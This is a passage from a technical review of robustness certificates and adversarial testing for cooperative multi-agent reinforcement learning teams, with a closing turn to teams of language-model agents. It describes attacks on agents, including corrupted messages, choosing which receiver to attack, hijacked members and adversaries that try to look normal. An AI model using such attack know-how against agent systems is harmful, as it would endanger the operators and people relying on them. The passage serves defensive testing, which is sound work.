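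The drawback is that the budget must cover every member and every step. Suppose a smoothed team wins 95% of its games with σ = 0.1. With a total budget of 0.1, it is still guaranteed to win at least 74%. Spread evenly over four members and 50 steps, that budget allows an alteration of only 0.007 to each observation. Allowing 0.02 for each observation requires a total budget of 0.28, which lowers the guarantee to 12%. If every member passed at every step with a radius of at least 0.02, certifying the actions would guarantee that alterations of that size leave the game unchanged, leaving memory aside. But if members often fail the test, the search for the lowest return may become too large to finish, while the formula for total reward still gives an answer.

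Kumar and colleagues obtained useful performance guarantees for short games. In a pole-balancing task and a single round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, their smoothed agents were guaranteed to perform better than undefended agents actually did under attack. The guarantee was no longer useful in a full game, so useful guarantees are likely to be difficult to obtain for long team games too.

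Later work on single agents extends this approach. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) certifies the average total reward by solving an optimisation problem, again with one budget for the episode. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, adapt that method to a score that penalises variable returns as well as low ones. They found that training an agent to avoid risk usually raised its certified lower bound, particularly for larger budgets, but that making it too cautious lowered the bound again. Training a team to avoid risk might also improve its certification, though they didn't test this.

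### A large radius can go with a poor team

A member that always waits has an unlimited radius, since no observation can change its action, and it is useless to its team. A less extreme version of this appeared in an experiment by Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*. Four members with a shared network had to reach their own goals on an 8 × 8 grid, each seeing only the 5 × 5 cells around it. Success is the share of members that arrive in time. The last column gives the worst result over 21 attack and noise settings:

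| Training | Mean radius | Success without attack | Success in the worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.088 | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| With altered observations | 0.139 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| With altered observations, then further practice that also rewards a larger radius | 0.141 | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| Larger radius taught afterwards from recorded play | 0.183 | 59.2% | 8.3% |
| With altered observations, larger radius taught afterwards from recorded play | 0.207 | 57.5% | 0.8% |

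The policy with the largest radius did worst in both success columns. Ahmed attributes this to its training on another policy's recorded games, which didn't contain some of the situations it later faced. Its choices were stable but often wrong. The policies in the second and third rows have almost the same radius, yet their worst results differ by 18 points, which shows the gap between member-level and team-level robustness.

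In addition, the radii apply to smoothed versions of the policies, while the success rates come from the networks without smoothing. When Ahmed smoothed the policies with σ = 0.1, success without an attack fell to about 65%. An operator would have to choose between an uncertified policy that succeeds 95% of the time and a certified one that succeeds about 65% of the time. Even the certified policy would have little protection against the attacks in this test. One of them could change each of the 75 numbers in an observation by 0.2, which amounts to a change of size 1.7, or 12 times the radius in the third row.

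This loss of performance may be avoidable. Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed single agents also performed poorly, and they recovered much of the loss by training agents to work with the noise. For agents that choose among a fixed set of actions, they trained an extra network to remove noise from each observation before the agent used it. The same could be tried for a team before anyone concludes that certification sacrifices too much performance.

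### Team certificates in 2026

The strongest recent certificate for cooperative teams covers what members remember rather than changes to what they see. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) estimate how often a member's memory would lead it to choose the wrong action in a given situation. They generate random memory contents, discard those that a trained classifier judges impossible, and count how many of the rest lead to a mistake. In a small single-agent navigation task, the error rate was 24% for random memories but 1.4% for plausible ones.

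In the team task, two robots standing in front of a box both have to push it. The certified error rate was 1.2% on a 10 × 10 grid and 1.7% on a 20 × 20 grid, with 99% confidence. The margins of error were 1.8 and 2.1 percentage points, so the true rates could be as high as 2.9% and 3.9%. These figures are for the worse of the two robots, and a joint push fails if either robot makes a mistake, so the team could fail up to twice as often. The margins depend on the classifier being as accurate on random memories as it was in validation.

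This calculation does not model an attacker, and it weights every plausible memory equally, however rarely that memory occurs in play. The result helps find members that misbehave after unusual histories, but it gives no bound on how far the team's return can fall.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to a limit for the whole team. They prove an upper bound on how much altered observations can raise a team's safety cost, a running penalty for events such as collisions. The bound grows in proportion to the size of the alterations and to the square of the number of affected members, so doubling that number can quadruple it. This is a reason to test several members together, although the actual damage may grow more slowly than the bound. The bound is also a general formula rather than a guarantee computed for a particular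 trained team.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) still lists as open the question of when checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee a team's safety. The 2022 method appears to remain the main reference for computing a limit on team return under altered observations, but anyone using it should first repair the weak points above.

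### Why smoothing can't cover a fully corrupted member

Smoothing certificates suit faults that disturb many members slightly, such as sensor drift or poor calibration. They allow every member's observation to change at once, but only by a very small amount. Few of the attacks in earlier sections change every member's observation at once.

An attacker with full control of one member's sensors can replace its observations entirely. If the numbers in an observation run from −1 to 1, moving one of them from one end to the other is a change of size 2. The radius can't exceed 3.3σ even if all 10,000 noisy copies agree, so certifying against this change takes a σ of at least 0.6. Covering all 96 of the stalker's numbers takes a σ of about 6, which would make the noise much larger than the observed values. Using a million copies would raise the limit only to 4.4σ.

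An attacker who controls the member's actions doesn't need to alter its observations, so no radius applies. The member's healthy teammates may also see it in places where it would never normally go, and these changes to their observations can be any size. Guarantees against unlimited changes to a few messages need a different method, which outvotes the altered messages instead of using noise to hide small changes.

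## Certifying a team against arbitrary messages from a few members

A member that can act sensibly on any two of the nine messages it receives doesn't need the other seven. It can also defend against false messages by working out what it would do given each possible pair and choosing the most common action. This works because a false message affects only the pairs that contain it.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, built the first certificate against corrupted messages for learned teams on this idea. Their method, the ablated message ensemble, works in two phases:

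1. During training, each member reads k randomly chosen messages at every step and ignores the rest. Nobody attacks the team. The result is the base policy.
2. After training, the member runs the base policy on every possible subset of k messages. If it chooses from a fixed set of actions, it takes the action with the most votes. If its action consists of continuous numbers, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of each number.

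The false messages can contain anything, so the attacker's budget limits only how many reach a member at each step. A team that passes a removal test has usually coped with losing a few members, but here each member must cope with losing most of its messages all the time, which takes special training.

### Counting the clean subsets

Suppose two of the nine messages are corrupted, and call a subset clean if it contains neither of them. Then 7 of the 9 single messages are clean, as are 21 of the 36 pairs, but only 35 of the 84 subsets of three. In general, if c of M messages are corrupted, C(M − c, k) of the C(M, k) subsets of size k are clean.

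Larger subsets give the member more information, but they are also more likely to include a false message. For nine messages, the share of clean subsets is:

| Messages per subset | Subsets | 1 corrupted | 2 corrupted | 3 corrupted | 4 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 89% | 78% | 67% | 56% |
| 2 | 36 | 78% | 58% | 42% | 28% |
| 3 | 84 | 67% | 42% | 24% | 12% |
| 4 | 126 | 56% | 28% | 12% | 4% |

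With four corrupted messages, a clean majority is possible only if the method uses messages one at a time. With five, no clean majority is possible, so the method requires that fewer than half of the messages be corrupted.

Lost messages reduce the same margin. If two of the nine messages never arrive and two of the other seven are false, only 10 of the 21 remaining pairs are clean, so the member would have to fall back on single messages.

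### What the certificate guarantees about one action

For continuous actions, the condition is that clean subsets are in the majority:

C(M − c, k) > ½ C(M, k).

The median then always lies within the range of values produced by clean subsets. If clean pairs produce speeds between 40 and 50, no false message can push the median outside that range.

The guarantee is useful only if everything within the range is safe. Suppose a robot is heading for a rock, and 10 clean pairs give a left turn while 11 give a right turn. If the 15 corrupted pairs all give straight ahead, the median is straight ahead, and the robot hits the rock.

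A clean majority isn't enough for a vote between fixed actions, because the clean subsets can disagree. If the 21 clean pairs split 8, 7 and 6 between three sensible actions, the 15 corrupted pairs can all vote for a fourth and win. Sun and colleagues therefore require that

votes for the winning action > C(M, k) − C(M − c, k).

The right-hand side is the number of subsets that contain a corrupted message. In this example it is 15, so the winner needs at least 16 votes, which ensures that at least one comes from a pair with no corrupted message. The member can check this condition at every step without knowing which messages are false. When it holds, the theorem guarantees that the base policy could have chosen the same action from k honest messages.

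Even so, most clean pairs may not support the action. If they vote 13 to 8 for left over right, the corrupted pairs can make right win by 23 to 13. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in its own voting protocol for language models. Eight honest agents split 5–3, two corrupted agents joined the minority, and a published tie-break rule turned the 5–5 tie into a fully certified win for the minority's verdict.

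To be sure that the winner is also the honest agents' first choice, its lead must exceed the number of corrupted votes. For pairs, that means a lead of more than 15, but even when all the clean pairs agree, they may win by only 21 to 15. Agreement among the clean subsets guarantees passing this stricter check only if they make up more than two thirds of all subsets. Single messages meet that condition (7 of 9 are clean), but pairs don't (21 of 36).

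### From one action to the whole return

For fixed actions, Sun and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold at every step, then

lowest return under attack ≥ lowest return of the base policy on random honest subsets, without attack.

Under attack, the member takes only actions that the base policy might have taken without the attack, so the whole game is one that the base policy might have played. The theorem treats the other members' policies as fixed, but the same argument seems to work if every member uses the method.

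The theorem's guarantee is weak because it refers only to the "lowest" result. The vote among nine scouts is the same method with k = 1. Since the only choices are yes and no, the winner always gets at least five votes, so the voting condition holds even when four scouts always report falsely. But the team is then right only when all five honest scouts are right, which happens 32.8% of the time if each is right 80% of the time. This doesn't violate the theorem, because a team that relied on one random honest scout would also sometimes be wrong. If each honest scout were right 99% of the time, the team would be right 95% of the time.

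Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the lowest return by running the base policy during training. These runs can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of subsets, so the estimate is unproved and probably above the true minimum.

For continuous actions, the guarantee concerns the expected return V:

V(under attack) ≥ V(base policy, no attack) − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between any two actions within the clean range, and ε_P is the largest difference in their next-state probabilities, summed over all states. V_max is the largest possible size of the return. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so V_max is 100. Even if ε_R is zero and ε_P is only 0.01, the guaranteed return is 99 points below normal. In a simulator without randomness, any two actions that lead to different states give ε_P its maximum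 value of 2, and the limit then rules out no possible loss.

Memory causes the same problem here as it does for certificates against small changes to observations. The count of corrupted senders restarts at each step, so an attacker may corrupt different senders each time. But a recurrent network can carry a false message from step 3 into every subset at step 10, and the theorems don't appear to cover such a network.

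### What the experiments tested

Sun and colleagues used two main tasks. In FoodCollector, nine members search a flat map for food of their own colour, and each tells a teammate when it spots that teammate's food. A member loses 0.5 points on every step until it has eaten its food. It also loses one point whenever it touches poison. In InventoryManager, ten distributors restock three products for 300 buyers and tell each other the demand they have seen.

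The attacker altered one, two or three of the messages sent to a chosen victim, using either simple rules or a policy trained to minimise the victim's reward. The researchers set k to 2 and compared the ensemble with ordinary training and with training against a learned attacker, using five seeds.

Under attack, the rewards of both comparison methods fell sharply, sometimes below the reward of a member that received no messages. One or two corrupted messages had little effect on the ensemble's reward. The ensemble also did better than the other methods against three corrupted messages, which is more than its guarantee covers.

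These results don't show that the certificate held. A FoodCollector member receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs, and two corrupted messages leave 15 pairs clean. When a member chooses from the nine fixed moves, the winning move needs at least 14 votes, so against the worst attack 14 of the 15 clean pairs would have to agree. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the voting condition was met, and they note that the method worked well without requiring that condition. A likely reason is that even their trained attacker was weaker than the worst case.

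Reading fewer messages may explain part of the protection. In one test, the FoodCollector member acted on a single random pair of messages at each step, without any vote. It did much better under attack than an undefended member, even though both messages were clean only 54% of the time.

The tests also measured the victim's own reward in tasks where members' actions don't affect each other, so they can't show whether the ensemble preserves coordination. Two StarCraft units could each take a sensible action based on honest messages and still shoot at different enemies.

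In a third task, nine members each saw small patches of a handwritten digit and had to identify it together, using messages they had learned to write themselves. The ensemble stayed accurate even when six of the eight messages a member received were replaced with random ones, though this is a mild test because random messages aren't coordinated.

### The price of deciding on less information

In FoodCollector, members that read larger subsets of the messages earned more when nobody attacked. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest subset size k that keeps clean subsets in the majority, or a smaller k if safety matters more. When k equals the number of messages, there is only one subset and no protection.

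Computing time is modest in small teams, since 36 runs of the network per decision is far fewer than the 10,000 that smoothing may need. But in a team of 30 with three corrupted messages, the recommended k is 5, and each member must evaluate 118,755 subsets.

A member can sample some of the subsets instead, but then the guarantee holds only with some probability. If it samples five random pairs out of the 36, a majority of those five are clean 66% of the time, so the chance that this holds at every step of a 50-step game is practically zero. *SMSR* (2026) applies the same calculation to false entries in a language-model agent's memory. If five runs each read five of 20 retrieved entries, one false entry can win the vote with a probability of at most 10.4%. By the same formula, the limit for two false entries is 40%.

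Filtering out false messages first would allow larger subsets. Sun and colleagues suggest running the policy on each message alone and looking for actions far from the median. In their test, two hijacked senders stood out from six honest ones. In the team of 30, removing one false message would raise the largest safe k from 5 to 8. But if the filter removed an honest message by mistake, only 35% of the subsets of eight would be free of false messages, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

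### Honest messages have to overlap

A vote protects a member only if several teammates can tell it roughly the same thing. Suppose one of nine teammates has seen an ambush and the others have seen nothing. Its warning appears in 8 of the 36 pairs, so the other 28 can outvote it even when nobody is corrupted. The method therefore tends to ignore information that only one teammate has, which is what makes partial observability meaningful by the standard of Ellis and colleagues.

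Ordinary training may not produce the necessary overlap. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that learned communication tends to concentrate in a few channels, and that damage to those channels can make the whole team fail. Before relying on a vote, a tester should check how often subsets agree when nobody is attacking.

The certificate also covers only the messages a corrupted member sends. Such a member could also block a doorway, ram a teammate or lure it away. The healthy members would then see a real change in the situation, which voting over messages cannot undo. A tester still has to measure this damage with an adversarial policy.

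### Which receiver to attack

Sun and colleagues attacked one selected victim, but an attacker may be able to choose its victim. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) studied how to choose which receiver to attack, which messages to use and when. Their attacker knows the whole system. It uses gradients to calculate how strongly each incoming message affects a member's choice of action, then targets the member whose most influential messages have the largest total effect. It attacks only when that total is high enough.

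The method did the most damage in half of 30 scenarios, where it outperformed the alternatives by 42% on average. The largest effect came in a traffic task with up to 20 cars, four junctions and a 10-point penalty per collision. When cars shared their full observations, attacking about half the steps lowered the reward from −28.2 to −218.4 and raised average collisions from 0.14 to 18.

The experiments never varied the receiver alone, but this task gives some evidence of how much that choice matters. Cars can only stop or go, so there is just one wrong action. Two of the older selection rules changed the victim's action on every attacked step, yet the reward stayed near −29. The new method changed it on 99% of attacked steps and did far more harm, so the difference must come mostly from which car was attacked and when. With attacks on about three quarters of the steps, however, an older rule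 did more harm, lowering the reward to −261.1, compared with −177.6 for the new method.

Teams that had learned a compact code called RIAL were hardly affected in the same traffic task, where the worst attack lowered their reward from −25.8 to −32.8. This is weak evidence that such codes are safe, because the attacker could move a message a distance of at most 1. RIAL's messages consist of two numbers, each 1 or −1, so changing one valid message into another requires moving it a distance of at least 2. An attacker who could replace messages outright might do much more harm.

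In a navigation task, some attacks raised the team's reward from 1.56 to as much as 2.04, which suggests that the team hadn't learned the task well. Testers should therefore compare attacks on several receivers and treat a higher reward under attack as a sign of poor training.

The ensemble's guarantee depends on the number of corrupted messages each receiver gets, so it covers an attacker who targets a different member at every step. It holds for the whole team only if every member meets the conditions. A tester can record how often each member's winning vote falls short of the required number, then attack the members that fall short most often.

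### Newer guarantees for messages

*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) drops the assumption that only a few messages are altered. It combines all the messages into one internal representation and computes a lower bound on the value of each action when that representation changes by up to an assumed amount. The member then picks the action with the highest lower bound. This suits disturbances that affect every message a little, but the guarantee does not cover a false message that changes the representation by more than the assumed amount. The bounds also apply to the network's estimates of value, which may differ from the team's actual return.

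Several 2026 methods extend the idea of outvoting a corrupted minority to written answers from language models. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then select the answer most similar to a large group of the others. With two malicious agents in a group of ten, this cut the success rate of every attack they tested to nearly zero.

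The proof assumes that honest answers cluster around the truth. For a group of this size, the selected answer can be about ten times as far from the truth as the honest ones, where distance is one minus the cosine similarity. If all the honest answers have a similarity of at least 0.98 to the truth, the selected answer is guaranteed a similarity of about 0.80. If they reach only 0.95, the guarantee falls to 0.49, and an answer with that similarity could easily be wrong.

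In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) have each agent score its neighbours' answers and discard up to F of those it rates below its own, starting with the worst. If at most F neighbours are unreliable and the network is well enough connected, every answer the agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But each agent does its own scoring, so it can keep a false answer that it finds convincing.

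## Training a team against corrupted members and testing it again

The certificates in the last two sections don't cover a member whose actions an adversary controls. The main defence against such a member is adversarial training, in which an adversary controls one member and learns to lower the team return while the other members learn to raise it. The healthy members can learn either one cautious policy that they always use or a policy that changes as evidence builds up about who is corrupted.

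### What a cautious policy costs

A small game from Li and colleagues' work on Byzantine faults shows the difference. Two members each choose one of two actions, 100 times in a row. The team scores a point when the actions match in one state and when they differ in the other.

Two healthy members with an agreed plan score 100. If one is corrupted and knows the plan, it can spoil every round and reduce the score to 0. A member can protect the team by choosing at random, since about half the rounds then succeed whatever its partner does. But two healthy members who both choose at random also score only about 50.

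Suppose one member is corrupted in half of all games. The team averages 50 points whether the other member always follows the plan or always chooses at random. It averages about 75 if that member follows the plan until its partner breaks it, then chooses at random from then on. The team then scores 100 when both members are healthy, and when one is corrupted it loses the first round and wins about half of the other 99.

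The game also shows why a robust policy may have to be random, since an adversary can learn to exploit any predictable choice. Li and colleagues therefore advise against building their method on MADDPG, whose policies are deterministic.

### Hidden types and changing beliefs

Li and colleagues call their model a Bayesian adversarial robust Dec-POMDP. Each member has a type, 0 for healthy or 1 for corrupted, which its teammates don't know. The types are drawn at random at the start of each episode and stay fixed until it ends. If a member is corrupted, an adversary's action replaces the one chosen by the member's own policy. The researchers assume that at most one member is corrupted.

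Each member works out how likely every combination of types θ is, given its own history hᵢ. By Bayes' rule, this belief is

p(θ | hᵢ) ∝ p(θ) × P(hᵢ | θ),

where p(θ) is the prior, the probability before the game starts. Li and colleagues train with a prior of 50% that nobody is corrupted, and they divide the other 50% equally among the members. In a team of five, each member therefore starts at 10%.

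Suppose a teammate walks away from a fight, which a healthy member would do 5% of the time and a corrupted one 50% of the time. The probability that this teammate is corrupted rises from 10% to 53%. If it happens again, the probability rises to 92%. A member too far away to see this learns nothing, so two healthy members can hold different beliefs about the same teammate and treat it differently.

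The difference between the two kinds of planning lies in the weights. Let V(θ) be the expected return when the types are θ and the adversary does its worst. Then

- planning on the prior (*ex ante*) maximises the sum of p(θ) V(θ);
- planning on the current belief (*ex interim*) maximises the sum of p(θ | hᵢ) V(θ).

A member that plans on the prior still gives its teammate a 10% chance of being corrupted after watching it desert twice.

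This contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a policy with memory, trained over whole games with types drawn from the prior, would also learn to react to a deserting teammate, since reacting raises its average return. In the experiments, the version without beliefs apparently had no memory either. The published settings list a policy network without memory for every version, and a recurrent network only for the beliefs. Some of the advantage of beliefs may therefore come from memory alone. A fairer comparison would give the cautious policy a recurrent network of the same size.

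### Why the guarantee arrives too late

Li and colleagues' guarantee for planning on the current belief holds only as time goes to infinity. Once the belief has settled on the true types, the policy is the best one for the team's actual situation, so no policy that compromises between several situations can do better.

The result doesn't cover damage done before that point. A marine that dies on step 5 because it trusted a corrupted teammate doesn't come back when the survivors identify that teammate on step 15. Discounting makes early steps matter even more. At γ = 0.95, the value Li and colleagues used in StarCraft, the first 20 steps account for 64% of the total weight in an endless game's return.

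The proof also relies on exact beliefs. Computing them with Bayes' rule requires a model of how healthy and corrupted members behave, which a deployed member doesn't have, so the method estimates the belief with a trained network. This estimate isn't guaranteed to ever reach the truth. Even exact beliefs would converge only if the history eventually contained enough evidence to distinguish healthy members from corrupted ones, and it may not for a member that never sees its teammate.

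### How the belief-based team trains, and how it did

The resulting algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, is an extension of MAPPO. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw the types from the prior.
2. Play the game. Each member's belief network reads its history, and its policy receives the belief along with the current observation.
3. Adjust the belief network towards the true types, which the simulator knows.
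4. Adjust the adversary to lower the return and, less often, the healthy policies to raise it.

The adversary gets five to ten times as many updates as the team, so that the team always trains against a near-worst-case response to its current policy.

To test the finished team, the researchers froze its policies and belief network and trained a new adversary against each member in turn. They repeated this for five training seeds. EIR-MAPPO came close to the best score possible under attack in all three environments: the matching game, Level-Based Foraging and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. It did about as well as a version that received the true types.

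In the StarCraft replays of a team that planned on the prior, the corrupted marine moved forward as if to help. Two half-healthy marines responded by falling back, a mistake that left a weaker marine exposed, and the enemy killed it. The EIR-MAPPO marines concentrated their fire and took turns shielding each other.

However, the tasks were fairly easy for the defenders. Three healthy marines can beat three enemies without the fourth. A corrupted marine can't shoot its teammates, and the researchers switched off collisions in the foraging game so that a corrupted forager couldn't block anyone.

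### Practice adversaries can be too strong

A team learns little from games that it can't win. Lee and colleagues varied the maximum number of members their interaction-breaking attack could target during training. A limit of one worked best for the team of two stalkers and three zealots, while the team of eight marines could still learn with four under attack. They also made the attack more frequent only when the team was winning at least 80% of its games.

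*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a more basic problem. When agents in a cooperative game train to expose each other's weaknesses, they learn to sabotage the task, and learning stops. The paper proposes allowing only policies that would be the best response to some possible partner. This restriction makes training more useful, but a hijacked robot can sabotage the task even when that is not the best response to any partner. Testers should therefore drop the restriction when measuring the worst case.

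### Grading adversaries by severity

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, argue that another drawback of training against a single worst-case adversary is that the training may find one that is only locally the worst, and the team then learns to handle little else. Their method, BATPAL, trains a team against adversaries of several strengths.

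It measures strength on a reference team that trained without adversaries:

severity = [J(normal) − J(this adversary)] / [J(normal) − J(worst adversary)].

For the team of two stalkers and three zealots, the researchers set the normal return at 15.3 and the worst at 4. An adversary that lowers the reference team's return to 9 has a severity of 6.3/11.3, or 56%. With four levels, it falls in level 3, which covers 50% to 75%.

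Each level has its own adversary, which learns to do as much harm as possible to the team in training while its effect on the reference team stays within the level. If the level allows reference returns between l and h, the adversary minimises

J(team in training) − λ log(J(reference) − l) − λ log(h − J(reference)).

The two logarithms keep the reference return between its lower and upper limits, because the penalty grows without bound as the return approaches either one. The constant λ sets how far from the limits the penalty starts to have a noticeable effect on the adversary. Because the penalty depends on the reference return, training has to include games with both teams. The healthy members' beliefs now cover the adversary's level as well as which members it controls.

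The theory behind the levels assumes that everyone sees the full state. One proven result is that adversaries with different effects on the reference team must also act differently, but the guaranteed difference is small. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, two adversaries whose effects differ by 25 points might differ in behavior no more than a fair coin differs from one that lands heads 62% of the time.

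Another result bounds how far a team can fall short of the best response to an adversary. At level k of K, the shortfall is at most k/K of the gap between the normal and worst returns. That is a quarter of the gap at level 1 of 4 but the whole gap at level 4, so the bound is not useful for the most severe adversaries. It also applies to a policy built for one known member and level, not to the single belief-based policy that BATPAL trains.

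### What the tests of BATPAL found

Kazari and Dán tested each team against ten adversaries. Four came from BATPAL's own training and three from the training of rival methods. The other three trained against a team with fixed policies. One of these, called ACT, simply minimises the return, while two versions of DYN also try to look normal. Gen-Maxmin trains a team against an adversary that attacks half the time, and RAP trains it against several worst-case adversaries. The table gives win rates:

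| Training | Five members: no attack / ACT / lowest of ten | Ten members: no attack / ACT / lowest of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAPPO | 96% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 46% / 37% |
| RAP | 94% / 20% / 8% | 100% / 78% / 74% |
| Gen-Maxmin | 98% / 22% / 0% | 100% / 79% / 49% |
| EIR-MAPPO | 96% / 35% / 7% | 98% / 75% / 61% |
| BATPAL | 98% / 72% / 38% | 100% / 89% / 78% |
| Trained against the adversary and told its type | 100% / 75% / 64% | 100% / 87% / 84% |

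BATPAL's lead under ACT is large in the five-member team of stalkers and zealots, and clear in the ten-member team with a healer. It also kept its normal performance, although it trained very little without an adversary. If the researchers' uniform prior covers every combination of member and level, only one in 21 training games for the five-member team had no corrupted member.

An adversary left over from EIR-MAPPO's training cut the five-member BATPAL team's win rate to 38%, so the true worst case is no higher than that, not the 72% measured against ACT. ACT did less harm to the team than any of the other nine adversaries, even though its only objective was to lower the return. Its search evidently missed much more harmful behaviour.

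These figures are also averages over which member is corrupted. A five-member team would average 72% if it won 90% of games when any one of four members was corrupted and none when the fifth was. To find such a weak point, a tester needs a separate result for each member.

The last row of the table estimates how much worse a team does without information about the adversary. In the ten-member team, BATPAL stayed within 8 percentage points of the informed defender under all ten adversaries. It was 2 points ahead under ACT, so the informed defender isn't a true upper limit. In the five-member team, BATPAL was more than 10 points behind under eight of the ten adversaries. The largest gap, 39 points, came at level 2, perhaps because a milder adversary is harder to recognise.

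With eleven marines, BATPAL's lowest win rate over the seven adversaries reported was 29%, compared with 40% for RAP and 39% for EIR-MAPPO. The number of levels can greatly affect the win rate. In the five-member team under ACT, three levels gave a win rate of 16%, four gave 72% and five gave 79%. In the ten-member team, all three choices gave between 87% and 89%.

BATPAL's main tests and Li and colleagues' method both assume that one member is corrupted, and that it is the same member for the whole episode. An attacker that switches between members would break this assumption.

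Kazari and Dán retrained the ten-member team for attacks on three members at once. It then won 32% of games under ACT with two members corrupted and none with three. Gen-Maxmin and RAP also won none with three. Without a run in which the same three members are missing, we can't tell whether better training could help or whether the seven remaining members are too few to win.

### When the true type was less useful than a guess

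Kazari and Dán also trained versions of BATPAL with parts removed or replaced. These are the win rates for the five-member StarCraft team:

| Version | No attack | ACT | DYN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned belief | 98% | 72% | 52% |
| No belief | 96% | 33% | 30% |
| True type in place of the belief | 100% | 34% | 42% |
| Four fixed adversaries instead of graded ones | 94% | 42% | 14% |

Surprisingly, the team in the third row did much worse under ACT when it received the right answer than when it had to guess. The informed defender in the earlier table won 75%, but it had trained against ACT itself, whereas this version had trained only against BATPAL's graded adversaries.

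The true type consists of the corrupted member and the severity level. It leaves out the adversary's tactics, which can differ considerably between two adversaries at the same level. A team that receives only "member 3, level 4" may respond as it would to the level-4 adversary it trained against. The learned belief changes with the adversary's behaviour, so it can carry information that the true type lacks. Kazari and Dán give a similar explanation.

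The loss of memory may also partly explain the result. As with EIR-MAPPO, the published settings list a recurrent network only for the beliefs, so replacing the belief with a fixed label probably removed the team's only record of the past. Giving the policy both the true type and a memory would separate the two explanations. Until someone tries this, the result is poor evidence that accurate information about a teammate is harmful. In a navigation task, the version with the true type did slightly worse than the version with the learned belief under ACT but better under DYN-1.

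Beliefs can also help a team perform well when no member is corrupted. In this case, the version without beliefs scored only 81% of BATPAL's result in the same navigation task, which is the loss from caution that the matching game predicts.

### Practice against false actions may not cover false observations

Li and colleagues found that RMAAC, which trains teams to handle false observations, failed when an adversary controlled a member's actions. EIR-MAPPO, which trains teams only against false actions, remained robust when the researchers altered one member's observations. They argue that a deceived member simply acts wrongly, and its teammates had already practised with such a member.

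The 82,620-experiment study, which has the same first author, contradicts this. In it, Li and colleagues cite EIR-MAPPO as a method that withstands false actions but remains vulnerable to false observations, although the paper they cite reports that it withstands false observations too. The two accounts may differ because the original test altered one member's observations, while the later study also covers alterations to everyone's. If every member sees something false, no healthy member can compensate, and the members' beliefs also rest on false evidence.

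Lee and colleagues provide further evidence that the type of training matters, though they tested teams with a missing member rather than a corrupted one. They trained teams of eight marines against false observations, false actions or both, then disabled one marine at random. Teams trained against only one kind of falsehood won substantially less often than teams trained against both.

The form of the false observations also mattered. Marines that had practised with the most informative parts of their observations blanked out won 88% of games with one member disabled. Those that had practised with random noise in the same places won 78%, and those that had practised with gradient-based changes won 39%. In the ten-unit team the figures were 89%, 72% and 78%, so the ranking of the last two depends on the team. A tester can't assume that practice against false actions helps against false observations,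 although these results don't show that it never does.

### The retest

Retraining produces a new team, and the old results no longer apply to it. A retest should go through these steps:

1. Freeze the policies and the belief network. Beliefs can still change during a game, but nothing should go on learning between games.
2. Measure the return with no fault, from the same starting states as before. Compare it with the old team and with an ordinary team that had the same amount of extra training.
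3. Train fresh adversaries against each member of the new team, with several restarts. Replay the saved adversaries as well, including any trained against other teams, and keep the lowest result for each member.
4. Search again for the most harmful sets of members, since retraining can move the weak point.
5. Try kinds of corruption that were absent from training, such as false observations for one member and for all, random actions, adversaries that try to look normal, two corrupted members, and an attacker that switches members during a game.
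6. Repeat the removal test.
7. Recompute any certificate, because the old one applied to the old networks.

In step 3, the new adversary has to learn from the new team's reactions. Changing an attack's random seed, as Lee and colleagues did for their evaluation, is not enough on its own. The old adversaries are still worth keeping, because in the BATPAL results one of them did far more harm than the new one.

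Step 5 can overturn a good result. ROMANCE, a method that trains teams against attacks on a limited number of steps, produced a five-member StarCraft team that won 97% of its games when no member was attacked. In Kazari and Dán's tests, the team won 5% of its games under ACT, an attack that controls a member for the whole game. They note that the comparison is unfair to a method designed for brief attacks, but an operator whose robot might be hijacked for an hour needs to know the 5% figure.

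The removal test is easy to forget after training against corruption, but teams trained against the Wolfpack attack still lost most of their games when one of five members was missing. The test also helps to judge a belief-based defence. If the return under corruption remains far below the return after removal, the healthy members are probably identifying the corrupted member too late or responding badly once they have.

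Beliefs also give an attacker a new target, because a corrupted member might behave in a way that makes a healthy one look corrupted. A tester can measure the possible damage by overwriting the beliefs mid-game to mark a healthy member as corrupted, then checking how much return the team loses.

If the retest shows that the team is weak against an attack, the designers will probably add that attack to the training, then retrain and retest the team. The team will then have trained on that kind of corruption, so it no longer counts as unseen. The tester should therefore withhold at least one kind of corruption from the designers until the team is final, and report the result on it whatever it is.

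## Applying the tests to teams of language models

A team of language models usually consists of ready-made models that nobody trained to work together. Written instructions assign each model a role, such as planner, coder or reviewer, and the models communicate in text. Removing a member and corrupting one also harm these teams in different ways, but published experiments don't consistently show that corruption is worse. One reason is that most of these experiments inject ordinary mistakes instead of searching for the most harmful behaviour.

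### An empty role

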